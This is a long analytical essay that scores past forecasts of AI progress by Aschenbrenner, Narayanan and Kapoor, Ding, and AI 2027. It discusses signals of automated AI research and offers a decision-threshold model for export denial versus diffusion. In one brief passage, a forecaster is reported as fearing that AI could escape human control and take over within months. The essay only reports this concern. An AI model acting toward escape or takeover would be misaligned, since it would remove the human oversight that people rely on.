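| Narayanan and Kapoor: AI products take a decade or more to change daily life, not a year or two | August 2024 | A quarter of American firms use AI, few have reorganized | Open, on track |
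| Narayanan, Kapoor and a co-author: longer reasoning helps most where answers are clearly right or wrong | December 2024 | Very large gains in mathematics and programming | Right |
| Ding: the productivity gains from AI take decades | 2023 | American productivity growth is ordinary | Open, on track |
| Ding: China is worse at spreading technology than at inventing it | 2023 | No comparable data on firms | Unclear |
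| Google memo: open models are quickly closing the gap in quality | May 2023 | The gap shrank to months | Right |
| Google memo: people will not pay for closed models when free ones are comparable | May 2023 | Closed models earn most of the revenue | Wrong so far |

### Aschenbrenner on capability and money

Aschenbrenner predicted AI capabilities well. He expected AI to master a test of graduate-level science questions within one or two model generations, and *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* finds that this took about 18 months. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.3% on the test. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) puts GPT-5.4 at about 83% on GDPval, a test of office work. Such scores don't show that AI can do a graduate's whole job, so the verdict in the table covers only tests.

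*I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the essay's opening chapter, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". That is weaker than saying it will happen, so the essay's defenders will have a fair reply if AGI doesn't arrive by then.

Aschenbrenner's prediction about investment is his clearest success. The *Scorecard* agrees, although its author runs a website of such verdicts and wrote them with a lot of help from Claude. Aschenbrenner also predicted that electric power would limit the largest data centres more than chips would. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* counts this as correct because the wait for large gas turbines reached six years. But developers were short of chips too, so although he was right that power would be a bottleneck, it is less clear that it was the main one.

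The revenue claim shows how much a verdict can depend on when it is made. In June 2026 the *Scorecard* judged revenue well behind the forecast, citing *How did Leo do?* (Harris, 2026), a March evaluation whose highest figure was about $60 billion a year. By August, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had passed $100 billion.

His wording is also ambiguous. In *IV. The Project* he wrote of "$100B+ annual revenues for big tech companies", which could mean all of them together or each one. In an earlier chapter he asked when a single company would reach that level and suggested mid-2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, below that level. Google and Microsoft don't report AI revenue in a way that shows whether they reached it.

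### Aschenbrenner on secrets, China and the government

In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner predicted that American laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party by about June 2026. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserted that China had "almost certainly" penetrated every leading laboratory, and War on the Rocks (2025) argued that Chinese intelligence services were very likely targeting them. These are informed suspicions. There is no public proof that China stole such a breakthrough, but the prediction may have been correct, because successful spies leave little public evidence.

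His prediction about open models is easier to score. He expected the best American laboratories to gain an advantage worth 10 to 100 times as much compute because they had stopped publishing their methods. Instead, the gap between them and open models was still only months. He had made an exception in case the laboratories leaked their secrets immediately, so he could treat every Chinese success as a sign of theft. But the *Scorecard* cites Epoch AI's view that some of DeepSeek's design changes were real innovations, so China's progress can't all have come from spying or copying outputs.

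One reader of the *Scorecard* objected that open models were still far behind and that investors clearly believed closed models had a lasting advantage. The author replied that secrecy which fails within months delays a rival but doesn't deny it the capability. That is a good answer for most uses, though a few months could matter a lot in hacking. The author would withdraw the verdict if the gap between open and closed models exceeded about 18 months for two generations in a row.

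Aschenbrenner was right not to dismiss China. In 2024 he judged its models at best comparable to those of second-tier American laboratories, and by late 2026 they were within months of the frontier. He thought China might catch up by building more than the United States, but its chip production is still far behind.

His prediction of a government project, "The Project", runs to the end of 2028. He left the project's legal form vague, saying it might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, but other parts of the prediction are easy to check. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and the leading laboratories would merge, at least nominally by choice.

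None of this had happened by December 2026, although a congressional commission had recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and the Department of Energy had announced nine supercomputers built with technology companies. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the department's largest AI system will have 100,000 Nvidia chips. Even if each chip matched three H100s, the system would have less than a fifth of the compute that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic also does not look like a step towards merging the laboratories.

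### Narayanan and Kapoor, Ding and the Google memo

In "AI scaling myths", Narayanan and Kapoor saw virtually no chance that scaling alone would lead to AGI. Almost no outcome could disprove that claim, because it covers only scaling "alone". Companies made their models much better after 2024 partly by training them to reason with reinforcement learning, and a defender of the claim could say that this is more than scaling. Aschenbrenner also wrote that month that enlarging existing models would run into a shortage of training data, but he expected the laboratories to overcome it with reinforcement learning and synthetic data. They did, so he predicted what happened next better than Narayanan and Kapoor.

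The essay also raised the possibility that scaling had already ended. This looked reasonable for a while. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project thought that no leading company had yet done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. OpenAI's rapid improvement in pretraining after February 2026 counts against the idea that little was left to gain.

A December 2024 essay by Narayanan, Kapoor and a co-author made a better prediction. They expected models that reason for longer to improve quickly at mathematics and programming, where an answer is clearly right or wrong, and saw less reason to expect the same improvement in writing or translation. People who think AI is an ordinary technology can therefore forecast capability well too.

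AI's slow effect on national productivity fits what Ding, Narayanan and Kapoor expected, but it is too early to give them full credit because their claim is about decades. Individuals have also taken up AI faster than they did older technologies. Similar shares of Americans and Chinese used generative AI at the end of 2025, which counts against Ding's claim that China has a diffusion deficit, but only slightly, because his argument was about adoption across whole economies rather than individual use.

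The Google engineer correctly predicted that open models would come close to closed ones in quality, but wrongly expected customers to stop paying for closed models as a result. The memo said this would happen if the free models were comparable, and a few months' difference seems to be enough to keep many buyers loyal. Convenience and reliability probably help too. The memo also suggested that very large models were slowing Google down, which is hard to reconcile with how much companies have since spent on them.

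### How the AI 2027 forecasts changed

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* in 2025, too late for the table, but its predictions are unusually precise. It describes a leap from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, which they considered the most likely year, although their median forecasts were somewhat later.

The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026. Measured progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, averaged across categories. Counting each of the 15 predictions equally would give 75%, but it would also give compute nearly half the weight, because seven of the predictions concerned it. At 65% of the predicted pace, the leap to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, the project put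 it between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Their errors went in both directions. They had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a similar pattern in a wider survey, whose respondents expected 88% on the same test by the end of 2025, when the result was 81%, and underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. On these measures, models scored lower in 2025 than forecasters expected and customers spent more, which is some evidence against the view that test scores run far ahead of real use.

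The speed-up of AI research got a much lower grade, 17%. Second Thoughts, a newsletter on AI, at first took this to mean that AI was giving researchers only 17% of the predicted help. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, corrected this, explaining that the grade measured pace and was so low mainly because they had overestimated how much AI helped in April 2025. They made that estimate before METR published its trial, in which AI slowed programmers down.

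Suppose the scenario put AI's speedup of research at 10% in April and 20% in December, but the true figures were 2% and 11%. The true gain would be 9 points, close to the predicted 10. But measured from the scenario's starting point of 10%, the gain would be only 1 of the predicted 10 points. The low grade is therefore evidence more of a bad starting estimate than of slow progress.

Their forecasts changed substantially as evidence came in. Between the scenario's publication and November 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI moved from 2028 to 2030, Lifland's from 2031 to 2035, and Thomas Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made only slight changes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

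METR's assessment of Anthropic then changed the minds of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all judged in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. By this they mean AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

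They took METR's figures to mean that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. If software and compute used to contribute equally to progress, as in Cotra's example, an overall factor of 1.7 requires software research to go 2.4 times as fast, compared with 1.9 times by the end of 2026 in the scenario.

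That conclusion depends heavily on METR's estimate, which is uncertain. At the low end of METR's range, if AI still caused 80% of the acceleration, it would contribute a factor of 1.24 overall and about 1.5 in software, and the world would be behind the scenario. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when the superhuman researcher would arrive, and their results ranged from early 2027 to mid-2028. But many of these methods start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

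Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that another forecaster, Paul Christiano, now thought AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. Christiano worried about AI escaping human control, not about one country dominating another. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.

The sceptics' checkpoints give a mixed result. Anthropic had predicted AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners by late 2026 or early 2027. In late 2025, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this about a 6% chance and set out what should happen first if Anthropic was right. By March 2026, Anthropic's engineers would work 1.8 times as fast as they would without AI, and by September, AI would usually complete engineering tasks that take a person many months.

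Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in March, more than twice the first checkpoint. Yet in October, OpenAI's agents completed only 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. The companies and tasks differ, but that doesn't explain a gap as large as the one between hours and months. AI was helping researchers more than the sceptic had expected, but it was still far from replacing them.

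### The mathematics of 2026

In November 2025 the two camps published a list of points they agreed on, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in Asterisk. They thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. They expected that in early 2029 people would still do most jobs and AI would "not be able to independently discover new science".

A year later AI was solving famous problems in mathematics. In November 2026 it produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Counterexamples, which are sometimes easier to find than proofs, made up only a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems.

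The joint expectation therefore proved wrong for mathematics more than two years before its date. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that an AI research system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, on the third day of a run. A human mathematician who did the same would get credit for an independent discovery whoever had posed the question, so the fact that people still posed the problems is a weak objection. One could also object that mathematics isn't science.

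The distinction between mathematics and laboratory science matters more. Software can check a proof, but a new drug has to be tested in patients. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the need for real-world feedback to limit AI, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis barely tests that prediction. The joint expectation is still unresolved for sciences that depend on experiments.

Both camps made the same mistake, so the mathematical result doesn't simply vindicate either one. It somewhat favours the *AI 2027* camp, which agreed to the 2029 date "only barely" and already thought much faster progress was plausible. If that camp had given early discovery a 20% chance and Narayanan and Kapoor had given it 5%, the result would favour *AI 2027* by four to one. Neither camp published such numbers, so the ratio is only an illustration.

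### Capability, diffusion and strategic effect

The people who expected a race to AGI made better predictions about capability. Aschenbrenner foresaw the broad course of progress. *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of progress in 2025 but may have underestimated it for late 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor were right about where reasoning models would help most, but their warnings about scaling were a poor guide to how much AI would improve.

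Narayanan, Kapoor and Ding have the better record so far on how AI spreads through the economy, although revenue has grown much faster than slow adoption would suggest. The Google memo was more accurate than Aschenbrenner about how quickly knowledge would spread between developers. *AI 2027* made a mistake similar to his. It imagined a leading American company 3 to 9 months ahead of its domestic rivals, but a later self-assessment put the lead at 0 to 2 months.

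It is too early to judge the predictions about strategic effect. Aschenbrenner expected the decisive military advantage to come after superintelligence, and the shift in national power that Ding describes would take decades. The small leads count against the superweapon view, because the forecasters who were most accurate about capability also overestimated how exclusive it would be. Lifland and colleagues now think China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself.

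A forecaster who correctly expected very capable AI should become only slightly more confident of a decisive strategic advantage when it arrives. Suppose that in 2024 someone gave a 90% chance to very capable AI, a 30% chance that it would then bring a lasting lead, and a 40% chance that the lead would become usable force. Their chance of a decisive advantage was 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 10.8%, and it rises only to 12% once capable AI arrives. For someone who gave capable AI a 30% chance but made the same other two estimates, it rises from 3.6% to 12%, so capability sceptics should revise their forecasts most.

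Correct predictions about how AI would spread don't easily carry over to military contests either, because hacking could decide a contest long before AI is in wide use. Forecasting the outcome requires knowledge of military systems and how quickly defenders can repair them, which test scores and adoption surveys don't provide.

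## Why the evidence may not separate the two pictures until late

The predictions of 2023 and 2024 did not settle the dispute, partly because both camps expected much the same from the first few years. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan agreed with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen of *AI 2027* that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Before then, all five expected research to speed up, though not dramatically, because the parts of it AI can't do would hold back the rest. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be normal at all if it arrived within a decade. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that in that case their view would have failed or stopped being useful.

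The agreement grew out of a workshop that CSET held in July 2025. Larsen, Kapoor and Nicholas Carlini, who later drafted the joint statement, spent two days looking for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none. Both camps expect AI to match or beat human experts on most existing tests within a few years. Neither would be very surprised if AI still sometimes failed to book a flight at the end of 2029. Record test scores and embarrassing failures therefore provide little evidence for one picture over the other.

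The joint statement does not cover the whole dispute about superweapons. Several countries could reach strong AGI at about the same time. AI would then stop being a normal technology without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reported from the same workshop that better data might not resolve the disagreement, because each side can explain away contrary evidence. If a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects fast progress can blame the software that connects the model to the computer. If AI takes over more research tasks, someone who expects slow progress can answer that those tasks were the easiest to specify and check.

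*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Narayanan saw no sign of an intelligence explosion in Anthropic's chart of automation levels. Even if AI did every task that people could specify, he expects people to remain a bottleneck, because they would still do the hard-to-define work between tasks. He points to programming, where AI writes nearly all the code in many teams, but the teams still need engineers and release software only moderately faster.

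### A threshold that changes behaviour suddenly

Partial automation can look unimpressive until it is nearly complete. Suppose AI does some share of research instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. Research goes twice as fast when AI does 50% of the work, five times as fast at 80% and ten times as fast at 90%. If the share started at zero and rose by 10 percentage points a year, research would take five years to double in speed. In the ninth year alone, it would go from five times its original speed to ten times.

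The two camps disagree mainly about the last part of research to be automated. Toner and colleagues arrange research tasks on a ladder, from engineering and running experiments up to proposing ideas and setting direction. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs and warn that good data on those rungs may arrive only shortly before full automation. Observers could instead measure how quickly AI moves from one rung to the next, but this would help only if the upper rungs are not much harder than the lower ones. People may also keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot do, which would add rungs to the ladder.

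Even a large speed-up leaves much of this open. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes METR's finding of a doubling at Anthropic as strong evidence that full automation will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. He thinks the doubling rules out the view that a shortage of compute prevents any large speed-up, but not the view that a shortage starts to matter later, which he always considered more plausible.

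A second threshold may lie between a research lead and usable force. In the earlier example of 20 independent systems, raising the attacker's chance of disabling each one from 90% to 99% would raise the chance of disabling all 20 from 12% to 82%. Hacking skill could therefore improve for years without making a disarming attack worth trying, and then a single generation of models could make it worthwhile.

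### Progress inside companies and governments

Companies use their newest models for research before releasing them. As Anthropic has written, public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development. Chan and colleagues found that mandatory reporting rules either don't adequately cover this internal use or don't specify what companies must measure. Even when a company cooperates, an outside assessment may not be published for months. METR published its judgement of Anthropic's mid-July models on 5 November, 16 weeks later.

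Secrecy also makes the absence of expected signs weaker evidence against a superweapon world. Suppose that if companies released every model immediately, the leader's public models would have a 60% chance of pulling a year ahead in a superweapon world and a 5% chance in a general-purpose technology world. If we started with a 20% probability of a superweapon world, seeing no such lead would lower it to about 10%. But if a leader in a superweapon world would hide its best models 80% of the time, the chance of a visible lead in that world would drop to 12%, and seeing no lead would lower the probability from 20% to only about 19%.

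The same reasoning applies to hacking tools that governments keep secret. Kapoor and colleagues all think rapid progress in secret is dangerous and want governments to watch for it.

### Statistics that arrive late

Official statistics might not show the change even when it is large. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded in October 2025 before she joined METR, Cotra described a pattern that mainstream economists often cite, in which electricity, television and computers all spread without lifting growth in the richest economies noticeably above about 2% a year. On this account, new technology keeps growth at its usual rate, so ordinary growth figures don't rule out a very important technology.

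The delay matters more when AI is improving quickly. The detailed productivity figures for 2025 came out in November 2026, 16 months after the middle of that year. If AI advances at twice its old pace, it makes 32 months' worth of progress at the old pace in those 16 months. Hiring figures from AI companies could be late too. Toner and colleagues point out that AI might sideline researchers before a company changes whom it hires or dismisses.

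### Policies that change the indicators

Governments act on these indicators, and their actions change what the indicators measure. Toner and colleagues note that compute controls could slow a competitor's ability to automate AI research at scale. If American chip controls have this effect on China, the gap between the two countries will widen. An analyst who forgets the controls may conclude that leads in AI grow on their own, and a government may take the effect of its own policy as proof that the policy was right.

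Suppose that, without controls, the probability that the gap widens is 0.4 in a superweapon world and 0.2 in a general-purpose technology world. A widening gap then has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the probability of a superweapon world from 20% to 33%. If strict controls raise the probabilities of widening to 0.7 and 0.6, the ratio falls to about 1.2, and the same observation raises the probability of a superweapon world from 20% to only 23%.

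Policies can also hide a danger. If defenders get early access to a new model and repair the flaws it finds, a year with few attacks may follow because the repairs worked or because the model was never very dangerous. Likewise, if companies agreed to slow down, as Amodei has proposed, their slower progress would be weak evidence about the technical limits of AI.

Before a policy such as a new chip rule has had time to work, analysts could partly correct for this by recording how much they expect it to widen the gap. Later, they could treat only the rest of the widening as evidence about AI. The estimate would be rough, but recording it early would make it harder to adjust afterwards to fit a favourite theory.

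### Many weak signals or one strong one

For these reasons, most evidence available before the threshold is likely to have a ratio near 1. If the probability of a superweapon world starts at 20% (odds of 0.25), five independent signals, each with a ratio of 1.1, multiply the odds by 1.1^5, or about 1.61. This raises the odds to 0.40 and the probability to only 29%. One signal with a ratio of 10 would instead raise the odds to 2.5 and the probability to 71%. It would take about 24 independent signals with a ratio of 1.1 to match that.

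The weak signals may not be independent either. Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, and progress on METR's measure of task length sped up by 40% six months later. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Someone who already knew that reasoning models worked would have learned much less from the second change than from the first.

Suppose, for example, that a new training method appears with a probability of 0.6 in a superweapon world and 0.3 in a general-purpose technology world. Three signals, such as a record score, a jump in AI-written code and a fall in training costs, each appear 90% of the time if the method exists and 10% of the time if it does not. Each signal alone has a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 in favor of the superweapon world. Multiplying the three ratios would give about 5 and raise the probability of that world from 20% to 55%. But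 the correct combined ratio is just under 2, which raises it only to 33%. More signals of this kind could never push the ratio above 2, because they are evidence only that the method exists, and the method is only twice as likely in a superweapon world.

The same problem affects expert opinion. The think tank IFP reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter that described full automation of AI research as close. They have better information than most people, but many of them work with the same models and talk to one another, so their signatures amount to far fewer than 1,300 independent observations. Mowshowitz recorded that many people reconsidered their forecasts after METR's assessment of Anthropic, but their changes of mind aren't independent evidence either.

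### Signs that could come earlier

Cotra thinks the right data could still provide a warning. She has a good record as a forecaster, having finished third in a contest to predict AI capabilities in 2025 (Mogensen and Stockton, *Beyond benchmarks*). In the 80,000 Hours interview, she proposed that companies publish their highest internal test scores every three months, whether or not they release a model. She also wants companies to run randomised trials of new internal tools by giving some teams access before others.

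She is especially interested in the share of code changes that AI both mostly writes and mostly reviews. Companies already boast about how much code AI writes, but research can't run at machine speed if a person has to approve each change. A low share would be good evidence against an imminent explosion, but a high share would be weaker evidence for one, because Narayanan also expects AI to take over nearly all well-specified tasks.

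The table combines Cotra's proposals with indicators from Toner and colleagues and from Chan and colleagues. The threshold here is the point at which AI can do virtually all AI research.

| Sign | When it could appear | Who would have to disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| Best internal scores on hacking, software and autonomy | Before the threshold, until the tests become too easy | AI companies |
| Share of code changes that AI both writes and reviews | Before the threshold | AI companies |
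| Results of internal trials of new models | Before the threshold | AI companies |
| Gap between the best internal model and the best public one | Before the threshold | AI companies |
| Division of research spending between staff, experiments and AI that does research | Before the threshold | AI companies, to governments or auditors |
| Faster work in chip design and manufacturing | Probably after software research has sped up, but before AI can build its own hardware | Chip designers, factories and their equipment suppliers |
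| New research insights arriving much faster than before | Late, but clear | AI companies |

AI companies already have much of the information needed to tell the two pictures apart, but outsiders have little of it in usable form. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 paper on forecasting methods, concludes that the field lacks real-time indicators of rapid capability gains and that the leading laboratories are best placed to measure the early signs.

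People would also have to agree in advance on how to interpret a measurement. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would require a productivity gain of roughly fortyfold, about ten times what it had observed, but offers its own guess that a fivefold speed-up of researchers' work would be enough. A credible report of a fourfold gain would therefore seem close to the threshold to one reader and very far from it to another.

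Cotra suggests that forecasters make detailed short-term predictions and explain how these follow from their wider views. The Forecasting Research Institute already does something similar with a panel of 100 to 200 AI experts, economists and successful forecasters. Its questions cover test scores and whether AI will be able to organise a real event. Such forecasts could reveal small differences between the camps early, but a few of these would only slightly change the odds that either camp is right.

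Companies have reason to keep their rate of discovery private, because a high rate would attract imitators and a low one would disappoint investors. They could send their figures to a third party that published only an industry average, but Cotra notes that with so few companies, people might guess whose figures were whose. She prefers public reporting to confidential reporting to a government, because a small agency might struggle to interpret the data and persuade others to act. A sceptic such as Narayanan would be more convincing if he saw the data and changed his mind. Toner and colleagues suggest a compromise of giving governments the sensitive details and the public more general figures. Some people at their workshop warned that strict legal duties could make companies less willing to share information informally.

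Events in 2026 give Cotra's argument some support. The joint statement forecast no dramatic acceleration of research before strong AGI, but METR found evidence inside Anthropic that progress had roughly doubled. In November, Cotra called METR's report the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years. Information from inside one company changed expert opinion before anything comparable appeared in economic statistics.

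Such information would be more useful for judging the superweapon picture if it covered both the leader and its rivals. Toner and colleagues suggest that the United States and its allies consider using their intelligence services to learn about foreign companies that American disclosure rules can't reach, but the public might never see what they find.

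## When the evidence should move strategy between denial and diffusion

Clear evidence may arrive late, but governments already have to decide whether to license a shipment of chips, restrict a model or pay for its use abroad. They can work out in advance which policies suit each future and what they would have to observe before changing policy.

### Eight possible worlds

Jake Sullivan was the American national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman built AI systems for the US government before studying law at Yale. Their Foreign Affairs article of January 2026, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, sorts possible futures by three questions:

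- Will AI progress accelerate towards superintelligence, or will AI stay "bounded and jagged", meaning excellent at some tasks, weak at others and limited overall for a long time?
- Will it be easy or hard to catch up with a rival's breakthrough?
- Is China racing to the frontier, or is it concentrating on using AI and copying American advances?

Each question has two possible answers, which makes eight possible worlds. The table lists the main task that Sullivan and Feldman see for the United States in each.

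| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China | Main American task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Racing | Reach the frontier first and secure it, perhaps with a new Manhattan Project |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | Not racing | Manage a large lead, slow down for safety and share access selectively |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Racing | Stay at the frontier while building defences against everyone else who gets there |
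| 4 | Yes | Easy | Not racing | Decide how to use a brief lead, and compete with cheap Chinese exports |
| 5 | No | Hard | Racing | Fund research and industry for the long term, and speed up adoption |
| 6 | No | Hard | Not racing | Turn a comfortable lead into better medicine, education and industry |
| 7 | No | Easy | Racing | Spread American AI abroad faster than China spreads its own |
| 8 | No | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the usual choice worldwide |

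Where catching up is hard, Sullivan and Feldman want the United States to protect whatever makes it hard, such as advanced chips, data centres and skilled people. If superintelligence is also possible and China is racing for it, they would tighten export controls as far as officials can enforce them, and guard model weights and data centres against theft and sabotage. They would also consider an agreement with China to slow down together, though they expect it to be fragile. If AI's capabilities are bounded, they would keep the controls but avoid hindering American companies that deploy AI abroad.

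Secrecy achieves much less when rivals can catch up easily, and the value of chip controls depends on why they can. If China can make good chips itself, the controls are nearly useless, but if it relies on distillation or theft, they still delay it somewhat. If superintelligence is easy to copy, Sullivan and Feldman would do much more to protect computer networks, infrastructure and public health, because many states and groups could get the same AI. If AI's capabilities are bounded, they would have the government help pay for American data centres and networks abroad, and they suggest that companies publish or widely license safe models.

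The superweapon world falls mostly within the two worlds that combine superintelligence with difficult catch-up. If superintelligence has a 50% chance and catching up would be hard in 40% of those cases, the chance of both is 20%. A superweapon world could be less likely than that, because a lead can last for years without letting the leader impose its will on a nuclear power. It could also be more likely, because even if catching up were easy, the United States might use a brief lead to block everyone else, an option Sullivan and Feldman discuss.

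Sullivan was in office when the United States introduced its first controls on AI chips, so he has a stake in the policy. But he and Feldman write that export controls could do more harm than good in some extreme cases where American and Chinese companies compete to spread AI that is easy to copy. They advise policymakers to choose the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, then hedge against the most dangerous worlds. Intelligence agencies would track how fast AI advances, how fast it is copied and how much China invests, and update the odds of each world. They give no numbers for when those odds should change a decision.

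### A rule for choosing

Let p be the probability of a superweapon world. Let a be the cost of needless denial, meaning how much worse off a country is if it chooses denial and AI turns out to be a general-purpose technology. Let b be the cost of mistaken diffusion, meaning how much worse off it is if it chooses diffusion and AI turns out to be a superweapon. The expected costs are

- denial: (1 − p) × a
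- diffusion: p × b

Denial is better when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × a, which rearranges to

p > a ÷ (a + b)

If pursuing diffusion when AI is a superweapon would do as much harm as pursuing denial when it is a general-purpose technology, denial is the better strategy once the probability that AI is a superweapon exceeds 50%. If mistaken diffusion would do nine times as much harm as needless denial, the threshold is 10%.

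Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. *The threshold model revisited* explains how Pauker and Kassirer derived it by finding the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have equal expected value. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, for example, doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, but they want to be almost certain of the diagnosis before giving chemotherapy.

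The threshold also determines how much evidence it would take to change a policy. At a 20% probability of a superweapon world, the odds are 1 to 4. If mistaken denial and mistaken diffusion would do equal harm, a government should prefer diffusion until it sees evidence with a likelihood ratio above 4. If mistaken diffusion would do nine times as much harm, denial is already better, and only evidence with a ratio below about 0.44 would reverse that. Two people who agree about the evidence so far can therefore recommend opposite policies because they disagree about how harmful each mistake would be.

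Many disputes about evidence may actually be about these harms. Needless denial loses sales, gives China more reason to build its own chips and invites retaliation. JPMorganChase notes that Washington has been reluctant to retaliate against Beijing while the US depends on Chinese minerals, which has exposed the limits of denial.

The harm from mistaken diffusion includes only the harm that denial would have prevented. If a superweapon in a rival's hands would do 90 units of harm, needless denial would do 10, and denial always works, then denial is the better choice once the probability that AI is a superweapon exceeds 10%. If denial works only one time in nine, the harm from mistaken diffusion falls to 10 units and the threshold rises to 50%. One in nine is close to the 11.5% success rate in Sytsma's test of late intervention by a follower against a leader with self-reinforcing research.

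The rule is useful only to someone willing to compare the danger of a rival's superweapon with the danger of denial. Some people would call the loss from a rival's superweapon practically infinite, which would lower the threshold to zero, so no evidence could ever favour diffusion. But the same reasoning could make the loss from denial infinite too, because denial can also lead to disaster, for instance if a rival that fears permanent defeat starts a war.

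### Waiting, and steps that are hard to undo

A government can revise its choice between denial and diffusion as evidence arrives. Suppose the probability that AI is a superweapon (p) is 20%, the loss from a false alarm (a) is 10, and the loss from missing a superweapon (b) is 40. This case is exactly on the threshold, because either policy has an expected loss of 8. Now suppose a test next year will correctly identify whether AI is a superweapon 80% of the time. If the government waits and follows the test, its expected loss is 1.6 from missing a superweapon (0.2 × 0.2 × 40) plus 1.6 from false alarms (0.8 × 0.2 × 10). Waiting therefore lowers the expected loss from 8 to 3.2, provided nothing goes wrong in the meantime.

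In a superweapon world, though, a rival might gain its decisive advantage before the test result arrives. In this example, waiting is still better unless the chance of that exceeds 75%. If evidence separates the two worlds only after the decisive moment, waiting has no such benefit. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes the same trade-off in climate policy. Waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a nearby tipping point favour early action.

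Rivalry also reduces the value of waiting. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players racing to deploy AGI when a failure would ruin both. Each suffers the disaster whoever causes it, so the choice between going first and going second depends only on the winner's prize, and a greater danger does not slow the race.

But Tan assumes that the loser gets almost nothing and that each side's rival will keep racing. The first assumption is the superweapon view itself, so the model shows what follows from that view without testing whether it is true. Tan cites an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which both sides can hold back if they decide before the race begins and the danger exceeds the advantage of being first. In Tan's own model, an agreement to share the winner's gains reduces the incentive to rush. A credible promise to share AI could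 therefore be useful even if AI is a superweapon.

Steps that are hard to undo can move the threshold a long way. Suppose either mistake would do 10 units of harm over ten years, which puts the threshold at 50%. If officials could lift an export ban after a year without lasting damage, a needless ban would do only 1 unit of harm. Chips already sold would stay in China, so mistaken sales could still do the full 10, and the threshold for a one-year ban would be 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. But a ban might persuade Chinese companies to switch permanently to Chinese chips, while a small sale might do little harm before officials stopped further exports. If a needless ban did 10 units of harm and mistaken sales did 1, the threshold would be about 91%.

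Whether they choose denial or diffusion, governments should ask before each step how much of it they could later undo. They can revoke a licence but cannot recall published model weights. Customers who find another supplier during a ban may not return when it is lifted.

Small trials are often better than waiting. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, a firm that waits keeps its options open but learns nothing about its own organisation, whereas it can learn something by running a pilot at a small cost. A government could similarly license a limited number of chips for three months and track where they go and what buyers do with them.

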